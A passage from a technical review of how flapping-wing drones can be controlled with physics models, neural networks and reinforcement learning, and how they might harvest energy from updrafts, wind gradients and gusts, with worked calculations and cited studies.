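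The slow computation is usually done on the ground, before flight. In *An Efficient and Accurate Surrogate Modeling of Flapping Dynamics* (2025), a network learned from a conventional solver's output how a rigid foil flaps in a current, and its predictions stayed stable for thousands of steps. A drone would only have to run such a network, which is quick. But the network is reliable only in conditions similar to those it was trained on, so the training simulations have to cover a wide range of gusts and wing motions.

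### Ruling out impossible answers

A penalty discourages violations of a physical law but doesn't prevent them. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* notes that a network can have a low loss on average and still break the law badly in a few places. For a drone, those violations could occur during sudden gusts, when the controller matters most.

Some laws can go into the network's structure instead. Take the roll torque T, which depends on the strokes of the left and right wings. On a symmetrical drone, swapping the two strokes must reverse the torque. The designer can guarantee this by letting a network g take the two strokes as inputs and defining

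T(left, right) = g(left, right) − g(right, left)

Swapping the strokes now reverses the sign of T, and equal strokes make T exactly zero, whatever values training gives to g. The network does not have to learn this symmetry from examples, and every recorded roll to the left also trains it on the matching roll to the right. Similarly, multiplying a network's output by the square of the wing's speed ensures that the predicted lift is zero for a motionless wing in still air. K. C. and Lee's guarantee that a drone exactly on course receives no correction used the same principle, but it constrained the controller rather than the physics.

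The drawback is that training cannot change a network's structure. If the left wing has a small tear, equal strokes will roll the drone to the left, and the formula above cannot represent that, however much flight data the designer collects. With a penalty instead, the data could at least partly correct the prediction.

A careless constraint could also stop the controller from learning to use the wind, which is what the Beihang researchers want. Drag opposes the drone's motion through the air, not over the ground, so it doesn't always slow the drone down. If the drone moves at 3 metres a second in a tailwind of 5 metres a second, the air overtakes it at 2 metres a second and pushes it forwards. A network that can only produce drag against the ground speed could never represent this push, so no amount of training would teach the controller to use it.

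Building in a law also leaves some training problems unsolved. *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* compared built-in constraints with penalties and found that, even with the constraints built in, the remaining loss terms began to conflict as training went on.

### Learning only the correction

Engineers already have fast, roughly accurate physical models of flapping wings, such as the quasi-steady formula. A residual model keeps the formula and learns only its errors. The designer runs the formula on recorded wing motions, subtracts its predictions from the measured forces, and trains a network to predict the differences. In flight, the controller adds the network's output to the formula's.

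Suppose the physical model predicts 0.18 newtons of lift and the true value is 0.21. If a network has to learn only the missing 0.03 newtons, a 10 percent error leaves it off by 0.003 newtons, compared with 0.021 if it has to learn all the lift. For a drone of about 21 grams, the weight that 0.21 newtons can hold up, the smaller error causes an unwanted acceleration of about 0.14 metres per second squared, and the larger one about 1.

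The comparison slightly favors the residual model because it assumes that both networks learn equally well. The part of the force that the formula misses is harder to learn than the smooth part it covers, and it also contains all the sensor noise. Even so, the residual network would have to be wrong by 70 percent before it did as badly as the other network.

A network can also correct a physical model from the inside. Liu, Song and colleagues, in *Physics-informed data-driven nonlinear unsteady aerodynamic modelling at high angles of attack*, did this for a missile and a fighter aircraft. Their paper appeared in the July 2026 issue of the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, four months before the Beihang proposal. At high angles of attack the air separates from the wing and takes time to reattach, so the force depends on recent motion, as it does on a flapping wing. Engineers often describe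 this with a differential equation, and a typical one is

τ dx/dt = x₀(α) − x

Here x is the share of the wing over which the air still flows smoothly, x₀(α) is the value x would eventually reach if the angle α stayed fixed, and τ is a delay. If τ is 10 milliseconds, x completes 63 percent of its change in the first 10 milliseconds after the angle suddenly changes. An expert normally has to choose the terms of such an equation in advance, and that choice limits how accurate the model can be.

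Liu and colleagues kept the differential equation and trained a network to reconstruct those terms. They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from earlier inputs. They tested their method on a missile that could only pitch and a fighter that could move in two ways. In both cases, it was more accurate than the traditional equation, an LSTM on its own, and a network that combined data of different quality. The comparison with the plain LSTM is the most useful one for drone designers, because it suggests that the physics contributed something the data did not. But neither vehicle flaps, and both move far more simply than a wing that sweeps and flips 44 times a second.

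Corrections are also the main reply to the objection about wrong equations. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) starts from an approximate equation and adds a learned term for whatever it leaves out. One network predicts the solution and another predicts the correction. The physics penalty includes the correction, so training no longer forces the solution to obey the faulty equation. The correction has to be learned from data that reveal the fault. Height recordings alone would not reveal the forgotten camera, because a heavier drone with proportionally more lift moves in exactly the same way. The designer would need to measure a force or weigh the drone.

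### Predicting the forces on a flapping wing

The aircraft and missile results are encouraging, but the evidence from flapping wings is more limited. Li (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for Flapping-Wing Vehicles*, trained a physics-informed network on simulated flapping flight. The training applied a penalty of weight 0.1 for breaking constraints and a smaller one, of weight 0.01, for abrupt changes. An output layer also kept the results within permitted limits. The training data covered 10 to 30 wingbeats a second and winds of up to 5 metres a second.

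Li gives no figure for the error in the predicted forces and leaves comparison with real drones to future work. The simulator computes the wing forces with a quasi-steady formula, so even a network that fits the data perfectly would miss whatever the formula leaves out. The simulator also recorded the forces only 50 times a second, which is little more than two samples per wingbeat at 22 beats a second. Lift rises and falls twice in each beat, so capturing it takes at least four samples per beat. A network trained on these data can learn the average force but little about how the force changes within a stroke.

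The inverse-mapping network of Sharvit and colleagues calculates the wing motion needed for a desired force. It contains no physical equations, but it has the advantage of having learned from a real wing. The researchers made 153 recordings of a plastic film wing, 7 centimetres long and 3 centimetres wide, beating up to 20 times a second. The imaginary drone's wings are close to this size and speed. The measured forces included wake capture and every other effect of the air on the wing, whether or not a formula for it exists. The wing stayed flat, so the forces did not include any effects of bending.

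On half of the test recordings, the network's average error in predicting wing angles was less than about 7 degrees. Each prediction took 2 milliseconds, less than a twentieth of the imaginary drone's wingbeat. A Transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, took nearly 20 milliseconds. Both would probably run slower on a drone's small processor. The main limitation is that Sharvit and colleagues trained the network on only one wing, so a new wing shape would require new measurements, whereas a physical formula includes the wing's area and speed and can be adjusted immediately.

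In September 2026, Li's *Bounded Channel-Adaptive Spectral Learning for Forward-Consistent Inverse Flapping-Wing Aerodynamics* took up the same problem using Bayiz and Cheng's older data from a wing flapping in mineral oil. When predicting 32 time steps ahead, a small, standard network with a memory had a mean squared error of 0.081, compared with 0.126 for the more elaborate design of Sharvit and colleagues. Li then added a learned correction based on the rhythm of the forces and capped its size so it could not overwhelm the main prediction. Over three training runs with different random starting values, the correction reduced the average error by about 11 percent, though it made one run 20 percent worse. Over five runs, the average gain at 32 steps disappeared.

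The same paper also describes a method that resembles a PINN, with a learned model in place of the equation. Li trained a separate network to predict the force from the wing motion, froze it, and used it to penalise predicted wing motions that would produce the wrong force. Raising the weight of this penalty from zero to 0.05 reduced the force error by 6 percent and left the average accuracy of the wing angles unchanged. But the force error was still about 2, on a scale where always guessing the average force scores roughly 1. When the frozen network received the measured wing motion instead of the predicted motion, its error was only 0.018.

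So wing angles that look nearly right can imply forces that are badly wrong. The frozen network may cause some of this error, because there is a small jump between the measured angles and the predicted one. A real wing never makes such a jump, and the network had not trained on any. Either way, a low error in the wing angles is not enough to show that a drone's controller will get the force it commands.

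Physical and learned models can also be used to check each other. In *Estimation of Aerodynamics Forces in Dynamic Morphing Wing Flight*, Gupta, Kim and colleagues (2025) used two methods to estimate the air forces on Aerobat, a bat-like flapping robot, while it flapped on a tether. The first, which is purely physical, tracks the robot's momentum and attributes to the air any change that the known forces do not explain. The second is a neural network trained to predict the air forces from joint movement, flapping frequency and the surrounding conditions. The two estimates agreed closely in all three directions, which makes each more believable but also means that the physical method did about as well as the learned one on a tethered robot.

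None of these flapping-wing experiments compared the same network trained with and without physical equations on measurements from a real wing. Sundar and colleagues made that comparison in a simulated flow with very few snapshots, and found a large gain from adding the equations. The gain would probably be smaller with plenty of measurements, since the data would already contain much of what the equations add.

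### Training through a simulator

Besides predicting forces, the system has to learn how to control the drone. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the simulator as a black box that takes in commands and returns a score.

A differentiable simulator represents a flight as a chain of formulas, one for each step, so the chain rule of calculus gives the exact effect of every command on the final result. Suppose a drone is on course to arrive 10 centimetres too low in one second. Adding 1 metre per second squared of upward acceleration for a fifteenth of a second makes it climb 0.067 metres a second faster, which raises it by about 6.7 centimetres by the time it arrives. The program can therefore make the command about 1.5 times as strong, or spread the change over several commands, by adjusting the values in the neural network that produced them. A trial-and-error learner would need many flights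 to discover the same correction.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, used this method at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to train quadcopters to fly through forests and other cluttered places. Their crude simulator treats the drone as a point with mass, pushed by thrust and slowed by air drag, with a short delay between command and response. The team measured the delay and drag on a real drone and used those values in the simulator. The loss penalized straying from the desired speed, getting too close to obstacles and moving jerkily. The controller trained on 64 simulated flights at a time, each lasting 150 steps, or ten seconds.

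Plain differentiation caused two problems. An early command affects every later position, so its calculated influence keeps growing until it outweighs everything else, a problem known as exploding gradients. The controller also tried to avoid obstacles that its camera could not see yet. Zhang and colleagues solved both problems by shrinking the calculated influence a little at each step. With their setting, an effect one second ahead counts for about 40 percent of its full value, and an effect ten seconds ahead counts for about 0.01 percent.

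The controller then needed only a tenth of the simulated experience that a standard reinforcement learning method used to reach its best score. It got through complex environments in 90 percent of attempts, compared with 60 percent for the best earlier method. It flew a real 365-gram quadcopter through a forest at up to 20 metres a second, with no further training after the simulator. Researchers still use the method for quadcopters. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) combines it with a learned estimate of future scores, and *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) applies it to moving gaps.

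Modeling the quadcopter as a point mass was good enough because the learned controller only had to choose the thrust, and a conventional flight controller turned that into propeller speeds. On a flapping-wing drone, producing the desired force with the wings is the hard part, so the simulator would have to include them. It might need steps of about a millisecond to follow the force within a 45-millisecond wingbeat. A ten-second flight would then take 10,000 steps instead of 150, which would make exploding gradients a much bigger danger.

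The simulator would also need a differentiable model of the wing forces. The quasi-steady formula is easy to differentiate, but it leaves out wake capture, so the controller cannot learn from its derivatives how to use that effect. A neural network that predicts forces from wing motion would also work. Li's September paper already differentiates through one to adjust predicted wing motions, though not to train a controller in flight. Such a network could include the effects that the formula misses, provided that both its predictions and its derivatives are accurate. A crude model was enough for Zhang and colleagues because the real drone behaved much like it. That is far less certain for a flapping-wing drone, whose lift depends on air that its wings have just disturbed.

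## Does a physical model make learned flapping flight better?

In simulation, a physical model helps a flapping-wing drone learn faster if the model is roughly right, but a bad model can be worse than none. The evidence from real flights is less direct. Flapping-wing robots have flown flips, sharp turns and accurate circles with controllers that rely on physics in various ways, but none of the experiments below tested the same controller in flight with and without the physics.

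### Hovering without a model

Extremum seeking, the method Eisa's group works on, needs neither AI nor an aerodynamic model. It relies on a wobble, which on a flapping-wing drone comes from the flapping itself.

Martini, Palanikumar and colleagues (2025), in *First Experimental Demonstration of Natural Hovering Extremum Seeking*, write the command to the flapping motor as

u = cû + aω cos(ωt)

The cosine is the regular oscillation from flapping, with angular frequency ω, and û is a base level that the controller adjusts. The constants a and c set the size of each part. The adjustment follows a single rule,

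dû/dt = kJω cos(ωt)

where k sets the speed of learning and J is a number that the drone should make as small as possible, such as the square of its height error.

An idealised drone with a mass of one unit and no drag shows why this works. If its upward acceleration oscillates as aω cos(ωt), integrating twice shows that its height oscillates as −(a/ω) cos(ωt), so it is lowest when the upward push is greatest. When the drone is above its target, J is therefore smallest at the bottom of each wobble, when the cosine is largest. Over a whole beat, û changes at an average rate of −½kaJ′, where J′ is the slope of J with height. Above the target, J′ is positive, so the base level falls and the drone sinks. Below the target, J′ is negative, so the base level rises. The rule does not use the drone's mass, wing area or lift coefficient.

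Ahmed Elgohary and Eisa first tried this in simulation. In *Hovering Flight in Flapping Insects and Hummingbirds* (2024), models of five insects and a hummingbird all hovered stably. In the same kind of simulation, the method settled faster and overshot less than a well-tuned PID controller, the standard type that reacts to an error, its running total and its rate of change. But the simulated animals could only move up and down, not pitch.

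Martini and colleagues tested the method on a real flapping robot with an external power supply. Two slack guide lines let it rise and fall but kept it from drifting sideways. The robot's head carried a light sensor, and J was the sensor's reading, which fell as the light grew brighter. The robot climbed towards a lamp, hovered about 80 centimetres up, and followed when someone moved the lamp. With the guides set closer together, the body could also pitch, and the controller adjusted a second motor that changed the pitch. It settled at about 20 degrees. The method worked in both setups with deliberate delays of 50 milliseconds in the sensing and 20 milliseconds in the commands.

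The guide lines kept the robot from drifting, so the experiment does not show whether extremum seeking would keep a free drone from tipping over. Martini and colleagues leave sideways motion and full three-dimensional hovering to future work. The method also needs a signal that reaches its maximum or minimum exactly where the drone should be, which a lamp provides but a collapsed building usually does not. The result is still a useful baseline. If a rule with one integrator can hold a robot at a height, the benefit of a physical model has to be shown in harder flying.

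### Physics only in the simulator

A controller that contains no physical model can still depend on physics if it is trained in a physics simulator. The best-known early example is the controller for Purdue's hummingbird robot, described in *Bio-Inspired Rapid Escape and Tight Body Flip* (Tu, Fei and Deng, 2021). Tu, a Beihang graduate, and his colleagues trained it by model-free reinforcement learning in a simulator with quasi-steady wing forces, then flew it on the robot. The robot carried the controller and an inertial sensor, but motion-capture cameras around the room supplied its position.

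The first of two test manoeuvres was an escape that biologists had recorded in hummingbirds, a retreat of about 21 centimetres with a half turn. Here the conventional controller kept running and the network added its own commands. The combination finished about 0.088 seconds sooner than the conventional controller alone, or roughly 18 percent and three wingbeats sooner. But it was less steady, with more drift in height and attitude and more variation between flights. Each average came from only four flights. The robot needed about 20 wingbeats for the escape, compared with about 10 for a real hummingbird.

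The second manoeuvre was a full flip. A conventional controller works against a flip because it tries to turn the robot upright as soon as it tilts. Tu and colleagues therefore let the network take over until the robot was nearly level again. During training, the robot first earned points for pointing its head at the floor and then for pointing it back at the ceiling. Because a simulated robot could keep rocking in the first stage to collect points, the researchers added a growing reward for stability in the second stage. On the real robot, six of eight flips succeeded. In the other two, the robot turned upside down but lost stability as it recovered. A flip took about 0.15 seconds and about 17 centimetres of vertical travel, or one wingspan.

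The escape experiment compared a conventional controller with the same controller plus learning. It measured the value of learning but did not test whether better physics in the simulator would have produced a better network. Training by trial and error took 75 to 90 hours on a desktop computer for the escape and 65 to 80 hours for the flip.

Later work on learned wing control has often been done only in simulation. In *A Butterfly-Inspired Agent Learns to Climb with Self-Generated Wingbeats* (2026), for example, a simulated butterfly learns to climb by reinforcement learning. The air forces depend on its speed, and its speed affects how it flaps next. Studies that fix the wing motion in advance leave out this feedback.

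### Two learners and a referee

Reinforcement Twinning is meant to provide the benefits of a physical model without depending on it. Two learners train side by side for the same task, one with a model and one without, and a program called the referee selects which one is in control. Schena, Marques and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Reinforcement Twinning* and tested it on simulations of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone in gusts and a tank of very cold liquid. In *Reinforcement Twinning for Hybrid Control of Flapping-Wing Drones*, Poletti, Schena and colleagues (2025) added the referee's test of whether the model can be trusted, and chose a flight problem in which the model is harder to learn.

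Their drone weighs 3 grams, has wings 5 centimetres long and beats them 20 times a second. It starts at rest and has to climb one metre and hover there, all within 1.5 seconds, or 30 wingbeats. It can move up, down, forwards and backwards, and it can pitch, but it cannot roll or turn. The score penalises distance from the target, but it penalises speed only near the target, so the drone can climb fast at first.

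After each beat, the controller sets how far the wings sweep, how much the plane of the stroke tilts and where the middle of the stroke lies. It calculates these from six errors (three in position and angle, three in speed), using 18 weights and 3 constants. Each learner has its own copy of these 21 numbers, so the two controllers have the same form and differ only in how they learn.

The model-free learner uses a standard method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict the future score of any command in any situation. Training then shifts the 21 numbers towards commands with high predicted scores.

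The model-based learner trains on a digital twin, a simplified simulation of the drone that the program keeps correcting. The twin uses Newton's laws for a rigid body and learns the air forces from recorded flights. It represents the average force over a wingbeat as a polynomial in the commands and the drone's speeds, with coefficients fitted by replaying those flights in simulation and comparing the simulated flights with the real ones. A version without the drone's speed predicted flights poorly. A version with speed and the squares and products of the commands did much better, with correlations above 0.99 between predicted and actual positions, and adding more terms barely helped.

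After updating the twin, the program solves a second set of equations backwards from the end of the flight to calculate, in one pass, how each of the 21 numbers affects the score. As in a differentiable simulator, the learner can then choose which way to change each number without trying the change in flight.

After every flight, the referee runs both controllers in the twin. It also computes a trust ratio, which is the recent change in the score of the actual flights divided by the change in the score in the twin. If the twin predicts a gain of 10 points and the flights improve by 6, the ratio is 0.6. If the flights get worse by 4 points instead, the ratio is −0.4, which means the twin predicted a change in the wrong direction. When this keeps happening, the referee lets only the model-free controller fly and pauses the other learner until the twin improves.

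Otherwise, the controller that performs consistently better in the twin flies the drone. If one learner is stuck or far behind, the referee can overwrite its 21 numbers with the other's. Each learner also benefits indirectly from the other's flights, because data from every flight train the critic and can be used to fit the twin.

Poletti and colleagues started the twin in three ways:

- **Fitted in advance.** With an accurate twin from the start, the hybrid quickly reached the highest score after five exploratory flights, and its 25 training runs hardly differed. The model-free learner on its own improved more slowly, ended lower and varied more. The model-based learner did most of the flying, and copying its numbers sharply improved the model-free controller at about the ninth flight.
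- **Random.** With a twin that began as guesswork, the model-based learner on its own was the worst of all. It was the slowest to improve, ended with the lowest score and varied most, because changes that helped in the twin often did not help in flight. The model-free learner did clearly better. The hybrid overtook it at around flight 30, after 45 seconds of flying time, and finished higher.
- **Wrong.** In the last case, the researchers fitted the twin to one drone and then trained on another, which was either 33 percent heavier or had its centre of air pressure shifted by 3 millimetres. The model-free controller did most of the early flying while the twin adapted. The score then rose quickly, and the drone reached its target with only a slight overshoot in the heavier case.

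Only the random-start case compares the hybrid with each of the two learners on its own. The first case compares it only with the model-free learner, and the last has no comparison. Poletti and colleagues show the margins as score curves, without percentages, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gain.

The random start also reveals a problem that would matter on a real drone. As the controller improved, it flew in ways that the twin had not yet been fitted to, so the twin became unreliable again and the referee switched back to the model-free controller. Fitting the twin to a varied set of past flights worked slightly better than fitting it to the flights that came closest to the target, because those flights covered too narrow a range of motion.

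All of this was simulated, including the flights that the method treats as real. The "real" drone has rigid, massless wings and quasi-steady forces, and Poletti and colleagues kept only the largest of the four force terms in their formula. The twin therefore had to learn the average of a smooth formula. With wake capture and bending wings, the twin could be wrong in many more ways, and if it were inaccurate, the method would rely more on the model-free learner.

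### A slow planner trains a fast network

The most impressive real flights come from a much smaller machine. Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025), in *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, flew a robot from MIT that weighs 0.75 grams, is 4 centimetres across and beats its wings 330 times a second. Thin wires supplied its power, six motion-capture cameras tracked it, and an external computer controlled it. (MIT's robot with its own sensors and computer is a different one.)

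The controller began as a planner that uses a physical model to look ahead. At each moment, the planner searches for the series of commands that minimises

Σ (‖eᵢ‖² + ‖uᵢ − uᵢʳᵉᶠ‖²)

where eᵢ is the predicted distance from the desired path at step i, uᵢ the thrust and torque commands, and uᵢʳᵉᶠ the commands in the original plan. (The full version gives each part its own weight and adds a term for the final step.) The commands have to obey the robot's equations of motion and stay within the limits of its motors. The planner carries out the first command and then starts again from the robot's new position. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

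Solving this problem takes too long for a robot that needs new commands hundreds of times a second. The researchers therefore solved it beforehand in simulation and trained a small neural network to imitate the answers. To keep the network from failing as soon as the robot left the planned path, they first simulated many disturbed flights to work out how far a disturbance could push the robot. They then trained the network on situations from all over this "tube" around the path.

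Solving the full problem for each of those situations would also have taken too long, so the researchers approximated the solutions. Along with each command, the planner calculates how the command would change if the robot were in a slightly different state. If being one centimetre too low requires 2 percent more thrust, the program assumes that being three centimetres too low requires 6 percent more. A single simulated flight of five to ten seconds therefore gave 100,000 to 400,000 training examples. The researchers then refined the network with a few more demonstrations from the planner. The finished network needed a few microseconds per command and ran 1,000 times a second.

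With it, the robot reached 197 centimetres a second and an acceleration of 11.7 metres per second squared. These are 447 and 255 percent higher than the previous best for robots under a gram, which implies earlier values of about 36 centimetres a second and 3.3 metres per second squared. The robot also performed ten somersaults in 11 seconds and stayed within about 2.5 centimetres of its planned path on average. It kept flying even though its power wires wrapped around it after the second and sixth somersaults.

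In another test, the robot darted back and forth between two points, first in still air and then in a wind of 160 centimetres a second. Its average position error was 2.9 centimetres in still air and 4.6 in the wind. The paper's wind tests used only these back-and-forth flights, although MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* describes the robot somersaulting despite wind. Sarah Bergbreiter, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved, told MIT News that the precision was especially impressive given how much small robots vary when they are made.

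The planner uses a simple physical model. Hsiao and colleagues treat the robot as a rigid body and average each wing's lift over a beat, leaving out wake capture and other unsteady effects. When the robot descended quickly through air that its own wings had pushed down, it lost about 5 percent of its lift. The model did not include this loss, but the controller compensated by commanding about 5 percent more lift.

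A hummingbird-sized drone could less easily rely on such a simple model. The MIT robot's wings make up less than 2 percent of its weight, and it turns at most about 6 degrees per wingbeat, compared with about 90 for BH-Fly.

It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from the physics. The new robot follows an earlier MIT design, so most of the improvement probably comes from the controller. But the earlier controllers also used physical models, though they were simpler and did not account for the motors' limits when planning. The comparison shows that planning ahead with a model works better than reacting with one, but it does not test flight without a model.

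Each network also learned to follow only one planned path. In the wind test, the controller had no information about the wind and pushed harder to stay on course. To use the wind, a drone would have to change its path, which would require training for many possible winds or replanning in flight.

### Calculating the force in advance

A physical model can also help during flight by predicting the command that a manoeuvre will need, which is called feedforward control. Suppose a bird-like drone banks at 30 degrees to fly a circle. Its lift now points partly sideways, so it needs about 15 percent more lift to hold its height. A controller that uses only feedback adds this lift after the drone starts to sink. With feedforward, the controller adds it as the turn begins, and feedback corrects only the model's errors.

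In *Leveraging Aerodynamic Modeling for Accurate Path Tracking in Flapping-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this on a drone modelled on a pigeon. They combined a quasi-steady force formula with a description of the drone as several connected rigid parts, so the model followed lift and thrust through each wingbeat. A search program then adjusted the coefficients until the predicted forces were within 5 percent of wind-tunnel measurements. In the banking example, a 5 percent error would leave roughly a third of the extra lift for feedback to correct.

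The drone followed a circular path outdoors with typical errors of 0.4 metres in radius and 0.3 metres in height. No other controller in this section was tested in free flight outdoors. Only the coefficients came from data, and the controller was conventional. Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports no flights with the feedforward switched off, so the accuracy could be due as much to good feedback as to the aerodynamic model. A pigeon-like drone in steady forward flight also avoids most of the problems of tailless hovering.

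### From the simulator to a real drone

A controller trained in simulation usually performs worse on a real machine, a loss known as the simulation-to-reality gap. At Purdue, for example, the simulated robot climbed better than the real one and hardly changed height during a flip. Tu and colleagues traced the difference to an error in their simulator's vertical damping, the air's resistance to rising and falling.

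During training, the researchers had already randomly varied the simulated robot's mass, its resistance to turning, and the noise in its sensors and motors, so that the network learned to control a range of slightly different robots. This technique, called domain randomisation, works well if the real robot resembles one of the simulated ones. But varying the mass will not teach the network about wake capture if the simulation leaves it out.

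Another approach is to put a fast conventional controller between the network and the motors to correct some of the errors. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a quadcopter recovering from a fall, sometimes starting upside down. It compared a simple controller with a more advanced one that relies less on a model because it uses the drone's measured response. The advanced controller made up for part of the mismatch between simulation and reality. The largest remaining difference was in how far the drone drifted. The researchers attributed this mainly to a sensor that estimates speed from images of the ground, so better aerodynamics in the simulator would have done little to reduce it.

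Such a controller would be harder to use on a flapping-wing drone, because the beating wings shake the sensors that measure the drone's response. But a controller can tolerate errors in the model if it has trained for them. Hsiao and colleagues deliberately introduced a 33 percent error in the conversion from commands to wing forces, and the MIT robot still completed its back-and-forth flight, though its average error rose from 2.9 to 4.7 centimetres. This suggests that a model with the right structure can be good enough even if its parameters are only roughly accurate, at least when the feedback is fast.

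### Separating the physics from the rest

Reinforcement Twinning comes closest to a fair test, because both learners adjust the same 21 numbers for the same task. But only one learner has a model, and a model does not have to contain physics. A twin made from an ordinary neural network would also have let the learner practise between flights. Poletti and colleagues did not try one, so part of the hybrid's advantage may come from the practice rather than the physics. The missile and fighter study in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics* did include a purely learned model for comparison, but only for predicting forces, not for control.

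A direct test would keep the drone, the type of controller and the number of training flights the same, and compare controllers trained with no model, a purely learned model and a physical model. *FlapSim* (2026), a simulation platform for flapping-wing robots, would make part of this easier because it has a hierarchy of simplified aerodynamic models. Researchers could train the same controller at each level and see where extra detail stops helping.

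The final flights should be on a real drone, or at least in a full simulation of the air flow, which Poletti and colleagues plan to use next. A simplified simulator gives an advantage to any model that shares its assumptions. The flights should also include conditions missing from the training, such as a gust or a heavier load. A physical model ought to help most there, because researchers can put a new mass directly into its equations, while a purely learned model may need more training flights.

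## Can a drone this small gain from air currents as birds do?

A drone that holds steady in a gust may still use more energy than it would in calm air. It gains from the wind only if it finishes a trip with more charge in its battery than it would on a still day. Birds save energy by rising in updrafts, flying between faster and slower air, and using gusts to gain height or speed. A hummingbird-sized drone could probably save some energy in an updraft, but its small wings make it a poor glider. The most impressive energy saving by a machine comes from a robot that does not flap and has flown only above a bank of fans.

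### Where the energy comes from

Mohamed, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunistic soaring by birds suggests new opportunities for atmospheric energy harvesting*, cover every kind of soaring with one equation. In slightly shortened form it reads

de/dt = (T − D)V/m + gW↑ − V·dW/dt

where e is the flier's mechanical energy per kilogram, T its thrust, D its drag, V its velocity through the air, m its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, W the velocity of the wind and W↑ the upward part of the wind. The term with T and D is the energy lost to drag, less whatever the motors or muscles put back. The term gW↑ is the gain from rising air. The last term is the gain from a changing wind, and its minus sign means that the flier gains when the wind changes against its direction of flight, as when a headwind strengthens.

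The drone gains nothing overall from a steady, level wind, because a tailwind in one direction becomes a headwind on the way back. If it could fly 450 metres each way in five minutes in still air, it could fly only 250 metres each way in a steady wind of 2 metres a second, because it would travel out at 5 metres a second and back at 1.

### Rising air

Updrafts form where the sun heats the ground unevenly and warm air rises (thermals), or where wind rises over a slope, a building or a line of trees. Mohamed and colleagues give speeds of 1 to 2 metres a second for weak thermals and up to 5 for strong ones. Vultures and frigatebirds circle in thermals. Gulls soar along the windward sides of buildings and ships, and even along roads and features the size of hedgerows. A small drone has also soared on a ship's updraft, using less than 5 percent throttle.

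Suppose a drone glides at 5 metres a second and its wings produce four times as much lift as drag. It descends about a metre for every four it moves forward, so it sinks at about 1.2 metres a second. To hold its height, it needs air rising at least that fast.

Kestrels find such air when they wind-hover, facing the wind and hanging over one spot while they look for prey. *A method for continuous study of soaring and windhovering birds* describes a wind tunnel with an artificial updraft, in which the local air speed ranged from 5 to 8 metres a second. Two kestrels chose places where the air rose at average angles of 10.4 and 14.1 degrees. Air with those speeds and angles climbs at about 0.9 to 1.9 metres a second. To hang there without flapping, a bird needs a lift-to-drag ratio equal to one divided by the tangent of the angle, which is 5.4 for the first kestrel and 4.0 for the second. The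 second kestrel's glide was therefore almost the same as that of the gliding drone in the example.

The imaginary 20-gram drone could not copy it, because its wings are too small. Their total area is 54 square centimetres, so gliding at 5 metres a second would require a lift coefficient of about 2.3. A thin wing held still usually stalls at not much more than 1. With a coefficient of 1, the drone would have to glide at about 7.6 metres a second, and with the same lift-to-drag ratio it would sink at 1.8 metres a second. To glide at 5 metres a second, it would need more than twice the wing area. A barn swallow also weighs about 20 grams, but its wings span more than 30 centimetres.

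Gliding would require other changes too. A tailless drone has nothing to steady it once its wings stop, and a passive hinge would let the air push a stationary wing to any angle. The designer would have to add a lock for the hinge, which would make the drone heavier.

The drone could keep flapping instead. Many birds do this in weak updrafts, and Mohamed and colleagues suspect that even pigeons routinely save energy this way unnoticed. Air rising at 1 metre a second supplies 9.8 watts per kilogram, or about 0.2 watts for a 20-gram drone. If the drone draws 4 watts from its battery and a quarter of that does useful work on the air, the updraft would save about 0.8 watts of battery power, or 20 percent.

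That figure is optimistic because hovering in rising air is aerodynamically the same as descending through still air. A drone in an updraft could lose some lift by flying through air its own wings had pushed down, as Hsiao and colleagues' robot did in fast descents.

Updrafts also come with downdrafts, but a drone can still gain height overall by slowing down in rising air and speeding up in sinking air, as birds and glider pilots do. If it crosses 10 metres of air rising at 1 metre a second and then 10 metres sinking at the same rate, it gains no height at a constant speed. If it flies at 4 metres a second through the rising air and 6 through the sinking air, it gains about 0.8 metres, minus the height lost to the extra drag of flying fast. The path matters as much as the speed. *Fine-scale flight strategies of gulls in urban airflows indicate risk and reward* notes that the energy a bird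 uses to fly can change dramatically depending on which side of a building it passes.

### Flying between fast and slow air

Albatrosses get energy from the wind even where it does not rise. Wind is slower near the sea surface than a few metres up. An albatross climbs into the wind, and because the headwind strengthens with height, the bird loses less airspeed than it otherwise would. It then turns and descends with the wind behind it, into slower air, which again adds to its airspeed. Mohamed and colleagues cite birds that kept this up for more than 13 days at 950 kilometres a day. Researchers have confirmed the technique only in albatrosses and shearwaters, though other species probably use it.

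For a wind that strengthens by σ metres a second with each metre of height, the rate of gain per kilogram is

−V²σ cos γ sin γ cos η

where V is the airspeed, γ the angle of climb, and η the angle between the flier's heading and the direction in which the wind is blowing. Flying straight into the wind makes cos η equal to −1, so the gain is positive in a climb.

The square of the airspeed is bad news for small, slow drones. Even on the best possible path, a 45-degree climb straight into the wind, the gain is only V²σ/2. Drag costs about gV divided by the lift-to-drag ratio. Setting the two equal gives the weakest usable gradient:

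σ = 2g / (V × lift-to-drag ratio)

For the drone that glides at 5 metres a second with a ratio of 4, σ is about 1, so the wind would have to strengthen by about a metre a second for every metre of height. A glider flying at 15 metres a second with a ratio of 20 needs a gradient one-fifteenth as steep. Both would need steeper gradients in practice, because turning adds drag and neither can climb all the time.

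Gradients that steep exist in thin layers behind sharp edges. Where wind separates from the crest of a ridge, fast air flows over nearly still air, and pilots have flown remote-controlled gliders in loops through such layers at more than 244 metres a second. The forces on the wings can reach several times the aircraft's weight, and the wings may flutter. A drone with film wings flying at 5 metres a second would be under much smaller loads, but it would have to find a layer perhaps a metre thick and cross it in the right direction every time.

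### Catching a gust

Gust soaring uses the same term of the equation, but the wind changes with time and the flier can't plan for it. Mohamed and colleagues filmed a jackdaw that flew out from behind a building into a strong headwind and shot almost straight up. Crows, swallows and several birds of prey seem to do this often.

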